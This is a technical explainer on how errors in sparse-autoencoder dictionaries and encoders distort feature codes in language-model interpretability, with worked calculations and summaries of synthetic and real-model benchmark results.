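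## One feature direction tilted by a known angle

Evaluations of learned dictionaries often report the cosine similarity between a learned atom and a true or matching one. A high cosine, such as 0.9, does not directly measure how wrong the code will be, but a short calculation gives the error when only one feature is active.

Suppose an activation contains one feature with unit-length direction d and strength a, so y = a·d, with no noise. The working atom d̂ also has unit length and makes an angle θ with d. If the decoder takes the inner product of y with d̂, which is also the least-squares coefficient for one atom, it reads

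⟨d̂, y⟩ = a·cos θ

The residual y − a·cos θ·d̂ is perpendicular to d̂. By Pythagoras its length is a·sin θ, and it holds a fraction sin²θ of the energy:

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Inferred strength | Residual length | Unexplained energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.98a | 0.20a | 4% |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.90a | 0.44a | 19% |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.80a | 0.60a | 36% |

For small angles, the loss of strength is proportional to θ², but the residual is proportional to θ. When cos θ is 0.98, the strength is only 2% too low, while the residual is a fifth as long as the signal.

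Calculating these figures requires the cosine between an atom and the true direction, which nobody knows for a language model. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.81 between matched atoms. If the errors in two such atoms were perpendicular, as independent errors nearly would be, each atom would have a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction. If both atoms tilted partly in the same direction, that cosine would be lower.

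### Weak activations that disappear

SAEs usually have a firing threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, describe the JumpReLU rule, which keeps a reading if it exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise sets it to zero. A latent (one unit of an SAE, with its own encoder direction and decoder atom) that reads a·cos θ fires only when

a > τ/cos θ

The tilted latent therefore misses activations with strengths between τ and τ/cos θ but still detects stronger ones. The upper limit is 1.02τ at a cosine of 0.98, 1.11τ at 0.9 and 1.25τ at 0.8. The fraction missed depends on how the strengths are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean τ, the tilted latent misses 2%, 11% and 22% of the activations that a correct one would detect.

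A JumpReLU SAE can compensate by learning a lower threshold for the tilted latent, though this also lets in more interference from other features. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest readings across a batch of inputs during training and uses one threshold for all latents afterwards, so it would have to lengthen the tilted latent's encoder vector instead.

### A tilt in a random direction

A method that operates on the residual, such as matching pursuit, may fit it with another atom. If that atom has inner product ρ with the direction of the residual, its response is ρ·a·sin θ.

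Suppose the other atoms point in random directions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angles between random vectors in p dimensions cluster around 90 degrees, which makes their inner products roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√p. The activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.021. Among 16,384 random atoms, the largest inner product with one fixed direction is then typically just under 0.09. (The largest between any two of the atoms is about 0.12, but here one direction is fixed.)

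The strongest false response is therefore about 2% of a at a cosine of 0.98, 4% at 0.9 and 5% at 0.8. Even at 0.8, no random atom would fire on the residual unless a were at least about 20 times the threshold. A pursuit algorithm that runs until the fit is close would still add many atoms with small coefficients, because the residual at this cosine has length 0.6a.

An ordinary SAE encoder computes every latent directly from y, without forming a residual, so tilting one atom does not change the readings of the others. Even if d̂ were perfect, some random atom would have a reading of nearly 9% of a.

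### A tilt towards another feature

The result is very different if the atom tilts towards a direction that the model also uses. Let d₁ and d₂ be two perpendicular features with strengths a₁ and a₂, and let d̂ = cos θ·d₁ + sin θ·d₂. The latent meant for the first feature now reads

a₁·cos θ + a₂·sin θ

When only the second feature is present, the latent fires at a₂·sin θ. At a cosine of 0.8, this is 60% of a₂, more than ten times the strongest response in the random case. This false response occurs on every input where the second feature is strong enough. Even at a cosine of 0.98, it is 20% of a₂, which exceeds the threshold once a₂ is above 5τ.

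An atom can also tilt away from the second feature, which changes the sign of the sine term. With both strengths equal to 1, a cosine of 0.8 and negative readings set to zero, the latent gives:

| Features present | Tilt towards feature 2 | Tilt away from feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both | 1.4 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first atom produces a false positive and the second misses the feature whenever both are present. The two atoms have the same cosine with d₁, so the cosine alone is not enough to predict either mistake.

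### Feature hedging

SAE training can itself cause such tilts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the second was present only in a fifth of those. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent's component along the second feature was about a quarter of its component along the first, which is a tilt of about 14 degrees, or a cosine of 0.97.

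A calculation without biases gives almost the same angle. If the latent tilts by φ, it captures an average energy of

0.2·cos²φ + 0.05·(cos φ + sin φ)²

which is largest at φ = 13.3°. The mean squared error is 0.050 for the correct direction and 0.038 for the tilted one. The SAE has no second latent, so it reconstructs better by representing both features imperfectly. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging.

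The second feature never appears alone in that experiment, so the tilt distorts the strength but causes no false positives. When the second feature could also occur alone, but was still more common with the first, the tilt remained under a weak sparsity penalty and disappeared under a strong one. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly in the last two settings.

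A language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, so some hedging is likely. To look for it, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old atoms moved within the space spanned by the new ones, beyond what random directions would explain. They found movement at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more of it at widths of 4,096 and below. This movement is evidence of hedging, but it does not measure the angle between the atoms and the true features.

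A wide enough SAE can hedge too if it allows too few active latents. In one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests, an average of 11 out of 50 features were active, but the SAE could use only five latents per input. Its learned dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88 under the same limit. They prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum in this situation. In a smaller test, they started training from the true dictionary, and the atoms still tilted towards a correlated feature. More data would not remove a tilt that lowers the training loss. Two runs can also share this tilt, so agreement between seeds can overstate accuracy.

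### Feature absorption

Sparsity creates another kind of tilt when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can save an active latent by building "starts with S" into its atom for "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and describe it with one parameter δ between 0 and 1. For a parent feature d₁ and a child feature d₂ that never occurs without it:

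| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder atom |
|---|---|---|
| Parent ("starts with S") | d₁ − δd₂ | d₁ |
| Child ("short") | d₂ | d₂ + δd₁ |

When both features have strength 1, the parent latent is 1 − δ and the child latent is 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)d₁ + (d₂ + δd₁), which equals d₁ + d₂ for any δ. The sum of the coefficients falls from 2 to 2 − δ, so a sparsity penalty favours full absorption. This calculation allows the child's atom, d₂ + δd₁, to grow longer than unit length. If atoms must have unit length, the sum falls only to 1.41 at δ = 1, but the penalty still favours absorption.

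At δ = 1, the child's atom is 45 degrees from d₂. The parent's atom matches its true direction exactly, but its latent is inactive whenever the child is present.

Absorption can also be partial. In a synthetic test, the parent latent's activation was 1.00 when its feature appeared alone at strength 1. When the child feature was also present, the activation was 0.22 at a parent strength of 1, 0.12 at 0.9 and zero at 0.75. The child latent's activation was about 1.27. These values fit the formulas with δ = 0.78 and unit-length atoms, so the child's atom had tilted by 38 degrees.

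The same paper documents the "short" example in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. The main latent for words starting with S detected them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for that word fired instead. The second latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a linear classifier for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. However, the second latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally did, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the direction from its atom eliminated most of its effect on the model's spelling answer.

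If the ideal atom for "short" were perpendicular to the classifier direction, a cosine of 0.12 would mean a tilt of 7 degrees. The learned atom would then have a cosine of 0.993 with the ideal one and would pass as correct in most evaluations. The small tilt matters here because the latent fires so strongly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure requires an absorbing atom to have a cosine above 0.025 with the classifier. About one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions would meet that requirement, so most of the evidence comes from a second one, that removing the atom has a much larger effect than removing any other atom. The measure does not count partial absorption, so it probably underestimates the total amount.

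Making an SAE wider therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, but those latents then act as a narrow SAE and hedge more. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues found that a suitable weight on this inner reconstruction made the two effects nearly cancel in a synthetic example. When the child features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs reduce "hard" absorption, in which a latent switches off, but are still prone to a "soft" form.

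### Several active features

Now suppose that the decoder knows which atoms are active and fits their coefficients by least squares. Let S be the correct support, and let D_S, D̂_S and E_S contain the corresponding columns. If the columns of D̂_S are linearly independent, its pseudoinverse D̂_S⁺ satisfies D̂_S⁺D̂_S = I. Without noise, y = D_S·x_S = (D̂_S − E_S)x_S, and so

x̂_S − x_S = −D̂_S⁺E_S·x_S

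This is exact for errors of any size. For one atom it gives −(1 − cos θ)a, the same loss of strength as before.

With two atoms, least squares can remove a false positive. If the first atom tilts towards d₂ and the second is correct, the fitted coefficients are

x̂₁ = a₁/cos θ and x̂₂ = a₂ − a₁·tan θ

When only the second feature is present, the fit attributes the shared direction to the second atom, so x̂₁ is zero, whereas the inner product gave a₂·sin θ. But when both features have strength 1 and cos θ is 0.8, the coefficients are 1.25 and 0.25, so the second coefficient misses most of the second feature's strength. In a hedging SAE, the second feature may have no atom of its own, and refitting then cannot separate the two features.

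With many active atoms, the result depends on whether the columns of E_S point in similar directions. Take 40 perpendicular features whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, and let every working atom have a cosine of 0.9 with its true atom. If the tilts are perpendicular to all the true features, least squares gives:

| Direction of the tilts | Signs of the true coefficients | Inferred size of each coefficient |
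|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular to one another | Any | 0.90 |
| All the same | All positive | 0.11 |
| All the same | Half positive, half negative | 1.11 |

Perpendicular tilts add like independent errors, to a length of 0.44 × √40, or 2.8, compared with a signal length of 6.3. Identical tilts with positive coefficients add directly, to a length of 17, and least squares shrinks every coefficient to reduce this false component. Identical tilts cancel when there are equal numbers of positive and negative coefficients, but this cannot happen in an SAE whose coefficients are all positive.

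When the working atoms are nearly parallel, D̂_S⁺ can magnify the disturbance. For two atoms with an inner product of 0.8, it can more than double the disturbance's length.

### When the encoder reads another direction

So far, except under absorption, the latent has read the activation along its own decoder atom, but an SAE's encoder has separate weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each feature as a pair of directions, one that determines when the latent fires and one that it writes when active. The two directions were closely aligned in the Gemma 2 SAEs they studied. In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder directions matched recognisable groups of input words, but almost no decoder atoms matched groups of output words.

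Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, measure the inner product of a latent's encoder vector w with its decoder atom, which they call the alignment score. For a unit-length atom with a score of 1, w must be d̂ plus some vector q perpendicular to d̂, and q can be anything. Suppose the true direction is 0.8·d̂ + 0.6·t, where t is a unit vector perpendicular to d̂. The latent then reads

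a·(0.8 + 0.6·q_t)

where q_t is the component of q along t. If q_t is zero, the reading is 0.8a. If it is 1/3, the reading is exactly a, and if it is −4/3, the latent reads nothing. The decoder cosine is 0.8 in each case, so it does not determine the activation.

Researchers disagree about whether a mismatch between encoder and decoder is a fault. Brzozowski and Chung found that alignment scores fall into two groups, one near 1 and one near zero, and they conjecture that latents with scores near or below zero are uninterpretable artifacts. The scores correlated at 0.65 with how well a second SAE reproduced each feature, but only at 0.32 with automated interpretability ratings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) instead calls an angle between the two directions "natural and benign", because the encoder has to separate inputs while the decoder represents a concept.

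A simple case supports the second view. For the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder vector (1, −0.75) has inner product 1 with the first atom and 0 with the second. It therefore detects the first atom without interference from the second, even though its cosine with the first is only 0.8. Its alignment score is also 1, so this case does not contradict Brzozowski and Chung's conjecture about low scores.

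But a score of 1 does not guarantee a good latent. Both latents in the absorption formulas have a score of 1 for every δ, including a parent latent that always switches off when its child is present. Brzozowski and Chung's training method, which forces every score to be 1, therefore does not rule out absorption. Forcing the encoder and decoder directions to be identical would exclude that solution, but it made reconstruction worse in their tests.

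An encoder can make errors even with a perfect dictionary. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder with one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code, even when the dictionary makes recovery possible. Solving for each code separately avoids this limit but does not correct tilted atoms. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, the dictionaries learned by SAEs pointed in substantially wrong directions, and solving for each code separately with the same atoms did not close the gap.

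## Sparse autoencoders tested against a known dictionary

When an SAE gives a wrong code, the fault could lie with its dictionary, its encoder or both. Synthetic data can separate the two. Researchers choose a dictionary D and random sparse codes x, compute the activations Dx, and train an SAE on the activations alone. They can then code new activations in three ways:

| Dictionary | Method of coding | Sources of error |
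|---|---|---|
| True | Solver, run separately for each input | Solver only |
| Learned by the SAE | Solver, run separately for each input | Solver and dictionary |
| Learned by the SAE | The SAE's encoder | Encoder and dictionary |

The difference between the last two rows is the amortisation gap, the accuracy lost by using one fast function for every input. To measure it, researchers freeze the trained decoder and re-code the inputs with a solver, usually FISTA, an iterative method for the lasso. Each round takes a step that reduces the misfit and then shrinks every coefficient towards zero, and a momentum term speeds up convergence.

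### Two scores

Both of the usual scores pair each learned atom with a different true atom. The decoder cosine is the average cosine similarity between paired atoms, using the pairing that maximizes this average. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between each pair's inferred and true coefficients across many inputs, averaged over the pairs.

A perfect SAE scores 1 on both MCC and decoder cosine. A useless SAE has an MCC near zero, but its decoder cosine is higher because each atom has thousands of possible matches. In 768 dimensions, a random dictionary of 12,288 atoms would have a decoder cosine of about 0.14.

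Correlation ignores scale. If a tilted atom's coefficient is always 0.8 times the true one, the correlation between them is still 1, so MCC does not detect errors that shrink a coefficient by the same factor on every input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* computes MCC on the pairs with the highest correlations, whereas *Beyond SAEs* keeps the pairs chosen by decoder cosine, which can only give an equal or lower MCC.

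### What a single encoder layer cannot do

The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues covers one-layer encoders that multiply the activation by a matrix and set negative results to zero (ReLU). It applies when there are more atoms than dimensions and any two atoms can be active together.

Three unit-length atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart, show why such an encoder must get some codes wrong. Suppose coefficients are never negative and at most two atoms are active. The inner product of any two different atoms is −0.5. An encoder that takes the input's inner product with each atom and sets negative values to zero recovers the code exactly when one atom is active, because the other two inner products are negative. For the code (1, 0.4, 0), however, the inner products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The encoder returns (0.8, 0, 0) and misses the second atom, while basis pursuit with nonnegative coefficients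 returns the correct code.

A different encoder matrix would not solve the problem. To measure the first coefficient correctly whichever other atom is active, an encoder vector must be perpendicular to both other atoms. Those two atoms span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and its output is always zero. O'Neill and colleagues prove the general case by comparing ranks. With N atoms, correct measurements would require a matrix of rank N, but measurements of an M-dimensional activation have rank at most M, which is less than N.

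The theorem shows that the amortisation gap is nonzero but doesn't give its size. Its criterion is exact recovery of the coefficients for every possible sparse code, so it doesn't conflict with guarantees like that of Arora and colleagues, in which one thresholding step finds the right support for most random codes. The argument doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap in a small problem with 16 atoms, eight measurements and three active atoms. They gave every method the true dictionary as its decoder, so only the inference differed. An encoder with a hidden layer reached an MCC nearly 10% higher than the SAE's single-layer encoder. Starting from the SAE's code and optimising it separately for each input gave the highest MCC, about 0.75.

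A shortage of measurements may be one reason the best score was so low even with a perfect dictionary. In simulations for *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, recovery began to succeed at about 2K·ln(N/K) measurements, which is ten for this problem. Another reason is that the true coefficients came from a normal distribution, so half were negative, and ReLU cannot return negative values. An encoder that returned every positive coefficient exactly and set the rest to zero would have an MCC of only 0.73. The experiment therefore shows that better inference helps when the dictionary is correct, but it does not reliably indicate the size of the gap in larger SAEs.

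### Wrong atoms and new combinations

The experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* are much larger, with 50 to 10,000 atoms, ten of which are active in each sample. They also test whether a method can handle combinations of atoms absent from its training data. In the training data, the first atom appears only with atoms from the first half of the dictionary, but in one of the two test sets it appears only with atoms from the second half.

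With the true dictionary, FISTA succeeded at every size, with an MCC of at least 0.95 on samples like the training data and at least 0.83 on the new combinations. A classifier trained on its codes was also about 97% accurate on the new combinations at predicting whether the first coefficient was above 0.5. The lower MCC on the new combinations may be partly an artefact of the test, because nearly half of the atoms never occur in them and correlation is undefined for a coefficient that is always zero.

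Re-coding with the SAE's dictionary worked far less well. The SAE's encoder, FISTA starting from zero, and FISTA starting from the encoder's code all had an MCC between about 0.15 and 0.4. A dictionary learned without an encoder, by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates, gave an MCC of 0.75 to 0.95 except at the largest sizes. The paper concludes that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

Re-coding did somewhat better in additional tests. The main comparison used a lasso penalty of λ = 0.1. With 5,000 atoms and a penalty of about 0.5, re-coding raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which is still well below the 0.95 obtained with the true dictionary.

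The codes for 5,000 atoms show how badly the SAEs did. Ten atoms were active in each sample:

| SAE | Atoms selected | Correct atoms among them |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 120 | About 1 |
| JumpReLU | About 300 | 1 or 2 |
| TopK | About 10 | Fewer than 1 |

Keeping the selected atoms and refitting their coefficients by least squares made the MCC worse, since nearly all of the atoms were wrong.

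The TopK SAE did much better with only 100 atoms. Its decoder cosine was 0.93, and FISTA with its dictionary had an MCC of about 0.87 on the new combinations. In a different test with 100 atoms, the TopK encoder's own codes never had an MCC above about 0.45, even on familiar combinations. If the two tests are comparable, replacing the encoder with FISTA roughly doubled the MCC. The paper gives conflicting decoder cosines for larger TopK dictionaries. In one place they are above 0.9 at every size, and in another they are between 0.2 and 0.35 at 5,000 atoms.

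A shortage of data may explain part of the failure at large sizes. The researchers trained on 5,000 samples at every size, so with 10,000 atoms, each atom was active in about five samples on average. They varied the amount of data only for 100 atoms, where increasing it to as many as 100,000 samples barely improved the ReLU and TopK SAEs, and the JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

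More expressive encoders do not necessarily handle new combinations of atoms either. In a test with three atoms in two dimensions, the training data contained atoms 1 and 2 together and atoms 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. An encoder with an added hidden layer gave almost perfect codes for the familiar pairs, but for inputs combining atoms 1 and 3, it returned codes that used one of the familiar pairs. A solver treats all pairs alike because it has no training data.

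### When re-coding helps

The experiments in *Beyond SAEs* used far more data, with a million samples in 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms in each. Even in the largest dictionary with equally frequent atoms, which had 12,288 of them, each atom appeared almost 5,000 times. The researchers re-coded the samples with the frozen decoders of ReLU and TopK SAEs. They varied the number of atoms and, separately, how unequal the atoms' frequencies were. An atom's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −β, so β = 0 means equal frequencies and a larger β means more rare atoms.

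For the ReLU SAEs, the results were as follows. The last column gives the part of the shortfall from a perfect MCC that re-coding removed:

| Atoms | β | Decoder cosine | MCC, encoder | MCC, re-coded | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 85% |
| 6,144 | 0 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 83% |
| 9,216 | 0 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 26% |
| 12,288 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 1% |
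| 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.967 | 0.832 | 0.954 | 73% |
| 3,072 | 0.7 | 0.702 | 0.564 | 0.605 | 9% |
| 3,072 | 1.0 | 0.334 | 0.182 | 0.207 | 3% |

When the atoms are nearly right, most of the error comes from the encoder and a solver can remove it, but a solver helps little when the atoms are badly wrong. TopK SAEs showed the same pattern. Re-coding raised the MCC from 0.86 to 0.95 at a cosine of 0.98 and made no difference at 0.23.

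This largely reconciles the three studies. O'Neill and colleagues found that better inference helped when they used the true dictionary, which has a cosine of 1. The 5,000-atom SAEs in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* mostly had cosines between 0.2 and 0.35, a range in which the table shows almost no benefit from re-coding.

In the first four rows, the number of atoms changes along with the cosine, so these rows do not isolate the cosine's effect. More atoms in the same number of dimensions make coding harder even with a perfect dictionary. By the 2K·ln(N/K) rule, the smallest dictionary needs about 470 measurements and the largest about 640, so 768 should be enough for both, with less margin for the largest. The last three rows keep the number of atoms fixed and show a similar decline, but the atoms' frequencies change, so these rows do not isolate the cosine's effect either.

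An average cosine can also hide large differences between atoms. A value of 0.78 could mean that every atom is 39 degrees off, or that about three quarters are nearly exact and the rest are no better than random. Re-coding might help in either case, but an analyst would have nearly correct atoms to interpret only in the second.

Reconstruction quality does not reveal a bad dictionary. With 12,288 equally frequent atoms, the TopK SAE explained 40% of the variance in the activations even though its decoder cosine was 0.18 and its MCC was 0.02.

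### Training without an encoder

If encoder errors also spoil the dictionary during training, removing the encoder should improve both. *Beyond SAEs* introduces a method on this principle, called Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning, or ConSDL. It is a form of alternating dictionary learning, and each training step has three parts:

1. Run FISTA with the current dictionary to find a nonnegative sparse code for each activation.
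2. Keep the selected atoms and refit their coefficients without the lasso penalty, to undo its shrinkage.
3. Hold the codes fixed and adjust the atoms to improve the reconstruction, with a penalty on atoms that are active together and point in similar directions.

With equally frequent atoms, ConSDL had a decoder cosine of at least 0.98 and an MCC of at least 0.94 at all four dictionary sizes. A solver could recover the codes at 12,288 atoms once the atoms were accurate, so the size of the dictionary alone did not cause the ReLU SAE's failure there. With 9,216 atoms and β = 1, ConSDL had a cosine of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.92. TopK, the best SAE in that setting, had a cosine of 0.45 and an MCC of 0.23.

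The supports were less accurate than these scores suggest. In that last setting, ConSDL selected an average of 128 atoms per sample, but on average no more than about 60 were truly active, so more than half of the selected atoms must have been false. False atoms with small coefficients barely lower MCC, but someone reading the code as a list of the features present would count them all.

Solving for each code separately is not enough. An SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit, a greedy method without the least-squares refit, was nearly perfect with 6,144 equally frequent atoms, but its MCC was 0.01 with 9,216. The alternating learner in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also failed with 10,000 atoms, and it did not give stable results in the ConSDL experiments.

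Their tests on Pythia-160M, with a dictionary of 12,288 atoms, suggest that the refit and the similarity penalty both matter. With FISTA alone, 9,767 atoms were never active. Adding the refit brought all of them into use and raised the explained variance from 69% to 92%, but about 3,200 atoms were near-duplicates of others. Adding the similarity penalty eliminated the near-duplicates.

For dictionaries of this size on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about 11 times as long to train per token as a ReLU SAE and about 60 times as long to produce a code.

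### Activations from real models

On real activations there are no true atoms to compare with, so researchers train several times from different random seeds and measure agreement between the runs. *Beyond SAEs* does this for two vision models and two small language models. On average, matched ConSDL atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and their coefficients had a correlation of 0.78. The corresponding averages over six kinds of SAE were 0.71 and 0.57. Some SAEs came close to ConSDL on one score, but none on both.

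In the synthetic tests, methods that agreed more across seeds usually recovered more of the truth. The correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. One exception was the matching pursuit SAE with 9,216 atoms and β = 0.7, whose atoms had a cosine of 0.61 between runs but only 0.20 with the true atoms. Comparing the codes revealed the problem, since the coefficients had a correlation of just 0.04 between runs. Nelson and colleagues recommend measuring the agreement of both dictionaries and codes because even a stable dictionary can allow different codes.

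Agreement between seeds also does not establish how finely a dictionary should divide the features. On activations from the vision model CLIP, a ConSDL dictionary with 3,072 atoms had one atom for golden retrievers. A dictionary with 12,288 atoms had six related atoms, for details such as fur, tails and puppies, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 to the original atom. A cosine similarity of 0.7 would count as a serious error in a synthetic test, but here both dictionaries may be reasonable descriptions at different levels of detail.

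Another approach is to test whether the codes are useful. For *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, researchers trained classifiers on codes from two language models to recognise properties of a text, such as its topic or sentiment. The average accuracies over eight datasets were:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
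| Codes from alternating dictionary learning | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, the codes from dictionary learning beat the SAE's codes on every dataset, which shows that per-sample coding is practical with 16,384 atoms. The margin over raw activations is only 0.17 percentage points for each model, and for Pythia-70M it is about as large as the reported uncertainty.

These results are weak evidence about the cause of SAE errors. The SAE and the alternating learner differ in both their dictionaries and their inference methods, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. Unlike the synthetic tests, the tests on text also do not withhold known combinations of concepts. Most importantly, a classifier can succeed with codes that are mostly wrong. In the synthetic data, a linear readout with an MCC of only 0.07 still ranked inputs by the one property of interest with a score of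 about 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Results on other measures are mixed. In *Beyond SAEs*, a classifier limited to the five most informative atoms scored 0.78 with ConSDL on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.80 for the best SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues used a language model to explain what each feature in GPT-2 responds to, then tested whether the explanation predicted the feature's activity on new text. Features from an encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and per-sample coding. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they did not train the per-sample method well.

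### When the model itself changes

Fine-tuning a model can make an accurate dictionary wrong. None of these three studies applied an SAE to a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on, but their experiments suggest how to find the cause if the SAE's codes got worse.

If fine-tuning only combines the same features in new ways, the old dictionary is still correct. The encoder may fail on these combinations, but re-coding with a solver should work, as it did with the true dictionary in the synthetic tests. If fine-tuning rotates the feature directions, re-coding with the old atoms does not remove the disturbance Ex. If it creates new features, the old dictionary has no atoms for them, and a solver may substitute similar ones, as the MU selector did when it replaced Ford with General Motors.

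One could therefore first freeze the old decoder and re-code the new activations. If that did not help, one could continue training the dictionary on the new model, and the old decoder may be a good starting point. In a test with 100 atoms in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, alternating learning reached an MCC of 0.94 in five rounds when it started from a TopK SAE's decoder, compared with about 50 rounds from a random dictionary.

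Training a new SAE from scratch would make the comparison harder to interpret. SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn different dictionaries, so a difference of similar size between the old and new dictionaries would not show that fine-tuning had moved any feature.
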